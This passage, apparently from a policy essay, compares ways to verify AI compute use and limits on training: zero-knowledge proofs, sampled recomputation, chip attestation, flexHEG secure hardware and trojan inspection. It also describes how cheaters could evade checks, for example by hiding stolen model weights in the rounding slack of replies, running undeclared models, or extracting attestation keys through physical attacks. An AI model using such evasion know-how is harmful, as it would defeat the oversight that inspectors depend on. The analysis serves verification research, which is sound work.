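A cap on training computation requires a proof about training, which is much harder because the prover has to cover both the model's predictions and the resulting changes to its weights, for a vast number of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. A model about 100 times larger took only about eight times as long.

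A training run of 10²⁵ operations, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. If proving every step took 1,000 times as long as training, the proof would cost $14 billion and occupy 100,000 chips for almost eight years. The figure of 1,000 comes from fine-tuning small models and may not hold for large runs, but it would have to be much lower before anyone would pay for a complete proof. At that ratio, proving a random 0.1% of the steps would cost about as much as the training itself.

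A proof of training would not establish that the data were what the owner claimed, or that the owner did no other training. The proofs of Avni and colleagues likewise do not cover the authenticity of inputs.

### What a valid proof leaves unsettled

If a user asks for a travel plan and receives a reply with a valid proof, the user knows that the reply follows from the prompt and the committed weights. But the proof would be just as valid if those weights contained a backdoor or could be used to design a weapon. An evaluator such as METR can fill part of this gap by testing a model and publishing its fingerprint along with the results. Users could then confirm that their replies came from the model the evaluator tested. This would improve on today's evaluations, in which outsiders have to take the company's word that it serves the model it submitted.

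The proof also does not show which machine did the work. Song says the claim is about possessing a valid record of the calculation, "not about which GPU executed what". He adds that producing the record later costs at least as much as honest inference, so a company cannot save money that way.

That reassures customers who worry about being overcharged. It does not help a state whose rival is willing to pay for secrecy and, as in Dickson's chatbot example, keeps a second model for requests that no inspector sees. Every proof would be valid, so better cryptography would not expose the second model. The state needs evidence about all the work its rival's machines do.

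### Running a sample again

The inspecting party could record the model's inputs and outputs, rerun a random sample of the inputs and check that the outputs match. This avoids the overhead of a cryptographic proof. Rerunning one request in 1,000 adds about 0.1% to the computation.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second run could produce a different reply even if nobody cheated. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues therefore want the checker to know the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. With the same weights, prompt and seed, very few tokens are plausible at each position.

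Rounding makes it difficult to reproduce a model's output exactly. *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a meeting of verification researchers in May, names the choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model as another cause of different outputs. A tiny difference can change a whole reply. If two candidate tokens score 7.301 and 7.300 on one chip and a second chip reverses their order, the model continues from a different token, and the two replies soon have little in common.

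A checker can deal with this by giving the model the recorded text up to each position and checking whether the next recorded token was plausible there. A near-tie between tokens then affects only one position. The checker still has to allow some differences, and more of them if the inspecting party distrusts the owner's chips and brings a different make. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes the problem of outputs varying between runs.

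A cheat can exploit the tolerance that a checker must allow for honest rounding, but this is a serious weakness only if the tolerance is large. Rinberg and colleagues are mainly concerned with thieves who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its replies. They estimate that inference servers generate about a terabyte of tokens a day, so without any check a thief could move a one-terabyte model in a day. Suppose a token takes up four bytes and the check leaves a choice between two tokens at one position in 100. The thief can then hide one bit at each of those positions, or about 0.3 gigabytes a day, and would need almost nine years to move the same model.

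Recomputation also needs a copy of the weights, which the owner does not want to hand over. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recomputing in isolated rooms. Network taps would capture the evidence, the parties would commit to the records in advance, and computers with no outside connection would check random samples. The plan keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice that could become the better one if they mature enough. That order seems right for now, because the taps supply an independent record of what went in and out, which a cryptographic proof lacks.

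The taps record only the traffic on the cables they are attached to. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which describes how to record a cluster's traffic, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope. Even within a declared cluster, someone has to confirm that no cable bypasses the taps.

### Reports signed by the chip

Attestation gets the evidence from the chip itself. The maker builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for that key. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. An inspecting party can then send a fresh random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprint. The inspecting party checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of software it has examined. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old response.

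This adds little to the cost of running a model. If the software the report identifies keeps a complete record of its work, the chip can also authenticate that record.

The inspecting party has to trust the chip's maker, which designed the circuits, wrote much of the low-level software and holds the root key that certifies all the others. Anyone with the root key could certify a fake chip whose reports look genuine. If China wanted to verify the use of Nvidia chips in an American data centre, it would have to trust an American company not to help its own government. The United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips in China. Song writes more generally that attestation moves the trust to the vendor's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks.

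The owner is an even bigger problem, because it has the chip. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these protections:

- Battering RAM defeated the protected memory of server processors from Intel and AMD. It needed brief physical access to the server and equipment that cost about $50.
- WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that was in good standing, again with physical access.
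- TEE.fail extended this to newer Intel and AMD servers for less than $1,000. The researchers also showed that the stolen keys could let an attacker run AI work outside the protection of Nvidia's chips while still appearing to have it.

Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for products sold to cloud customers, since a large cloud company has guards, a reputation to protect and little reason to attack its own machines. But these attacks matter most in an agreement between rivals, because the party under suspicion owns the building, employs the guards and can spend months alone with the hardware.

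An inspecting party with a register of chips might detect a stolen key if one chip appeared to do more work than a single chip can, but a careful cheat would stay below that limit.

Anthropic is interested in the same technology for a different reason. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* introduces a paper written with the security company Irregular, and Irregular says the paper is about protecting model weights and users' data. The model's owner wants that protection to work, so a system that keeps intruders out may be of little use against an owner who wants to defeat it.

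*AViD Workshop 2026* reaches much the same conclusion. It says that reports from trusted hardware alone are probably not enough against a state that controls the data centre, and that outside measurements, such as power use, are likely harder to manipulate in some ways. It adds that current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

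Ordinary chips are not built to resist tampering by their owners, so some researchers want to build chips that are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes such hardware, called flexHEG. Dalrymple came up with the original idea. Ammann and Dalrymple are also leading advocates of certificates, and flexHEG is the hardware they have in mind.

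Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs build a secure processor, which they call the guarantee processor, to sit beside each AI chip. It would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and all of that chip's memory. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, keep a record of the work and sign claims about it. Its design would be open for anyone to examine, so the parties would not have to rely on one company's secret technology.

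Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁵ operations and a run uses 10,000 chips. Each guarantee processor would count the operations of its own chip. The processors would then exchange signed totals and issue a single statement that the model had stayed under the cap, without revealing the exact number or the code. They could also sign a statement that nobody had ever used these chips to train a model above the cap, which no cryptographic proof of a single training run can establish. That statement would not cover other chips, so the rest of the inspection regime would still have to find undeclared sites.

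The enclosure is meant to keep the owner out. If its sensors detected interference, a separate circuit would erase the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. An owner who opened the case would have a working AI chip that could no longer sign anything. The parties could also have the circuit destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

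Destroying the chip makes false alarms expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 misfired each year, a centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. Erasing only the keys would cost less, since the owner could have the chips examined and certified again. But a cheat could then open the cases and use the chips for forbidden work, though it would have to explain why they had stopped reporting.

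The guarantee processors could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large training run without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor might block its chip unless it regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. The updates would help repair faults, but whoever signs them could shut down a country's AI chips by withholding updates. Petrie and colleagues say that the power to set the rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A major power would hardly accept an arrangement that let its rivals outvote it and switch off its data centres.

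Some proposed uses raise the question of identity again. Petrie and colleagues imagine a military drone whose chip reports the limits on its behaviour, but they say that ensuring nobody could swap out the chip in a conflict would be very difficult. The same problem arises, less dramatically, with any device that an inspector certifies and then leaves behind.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible and think the key components could be developed in the coming years. They add that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart's optimistic estimate for secure processors and enclosures was two to five years.

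### Whether the chip matches its design

The parties can learn from an open design what the factory should have made, but somebody at the factory could add a hardware trojan, which is a secret change to a chip that makes it misbehave under certain conditions. For example, a small added circuit could stop the guarantee processor's counter when a particular 128-bit number passes through it. Testers would have almost no chance of finding that number, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities.

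Even a microscope may not reveal that a chip has been altered. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) describes trojans that add no wires or transistors. They change only the chemical treatment of a few existing transistors, so the chip's visible layout stays the same. One example weakened a random-number generator based on Intel's design, and its output still passed the standard tests.

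Inspection works better against added or altered circuits. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four chips with the design files. One group had secretly changed the files in 40 places, to imitate chips that did not match their design, and the other group found 37 of the changes. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million small building blocks. At that rate, a processor with 15 million blocks would produce about 5,000 false alarms for people to check.

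The leading AI chips use much finer technology than any of these four. X-rays may eventually help. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used them to image a tiny piece of a modern AMD processor at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but imaging a whole chip in that detail is a much larger task.

The flexHEG design may make the problem easier, because the guarantee processor is the part that most needs inspection. If an older chipmaking technology were fast enough for this processor, the parties could choose one that microscopes can check reliably. It would be acceptable for the AI chip to be harder to inspect, as long as it could communicate only through the guarantee processor. Somebody would still have to rule out a hidden radio or an extra connection.

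Microscopic inspection destroys the chip, so it can be used only on random samples, like those that Aarne and Petrie proposed. The remaining chips must travel from the factory to the rival's building without anyone replacing them. Later checks are harder because the enclosure that protects the chips from their owner also keeps inspectors out. For this reason, Petrie and colleagues say that all relevant parties would have to be satisfied with the supply chain's security and monitoring.

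### The methods compared

The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much they depend on trust in hardware.

| Method | What it establishes | What the inspecting party must still trust | Cost | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | A reply follows from a prompt and committed weights | The cryptography and the checker | About 70 to 95 times the chip time for each token proved | Prototype for a 400-billion-weight model, with at most 1,024 tokens |
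| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Committed weights follow from certain data and a program | The cryptography and the checker, and some other evidence that the data are genuine | About 1,000 times the computation for fine-tuning | Short pieces of training on models with up to 13 billion weights |
| Recomputing a sample | Recorded replies are consistent with certain weights | The completeness of the record and the computers that repeat the work | About the cost of running the sample once more | Prototypes, but rivals would need a shared secure site |
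| Attestation | A key from a certain chip signed a report about its software | The chip's maker, and the owner's inability to extract the key | Low | On sale, but defeated by cheap physical attacks |
| FlexHEG | What a set of sealed chips did | The factory, the enclosure and whoever signs the updates | New hardware for every chip covered | A proposal that depends on further research |

### Anthropic's prototypes

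Anthropic has gone furthest among the leading AI companies in announcing plans of this kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that it publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic later moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to concentrate on more ordinary security improvements.

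On 19 October, Anthropic announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that runs on production inference and checks whether outputs come from specific weights. While developing it, the company began signing all tokens passed between its internal systems. The signatures have exposed one very rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks that several methods can protect the integrity of its outputs and that "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach.

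FlashProve followed two weeks later. Ticong reports that it uses a different method from the one in the roadmap, that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and that the company has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services. Outsiders therefore have only Anthropic's word about the system it does use, because the one they can check is not in use.

That drawback matters less for Anthropic's purpose, which is to detect whether an intruder or a fault has altered a model's output. Anthropic holds the signing keys and has good reason to protect them. A state that wanted to hide a forbidden model would also hold its own keys, and could sign anything with them.
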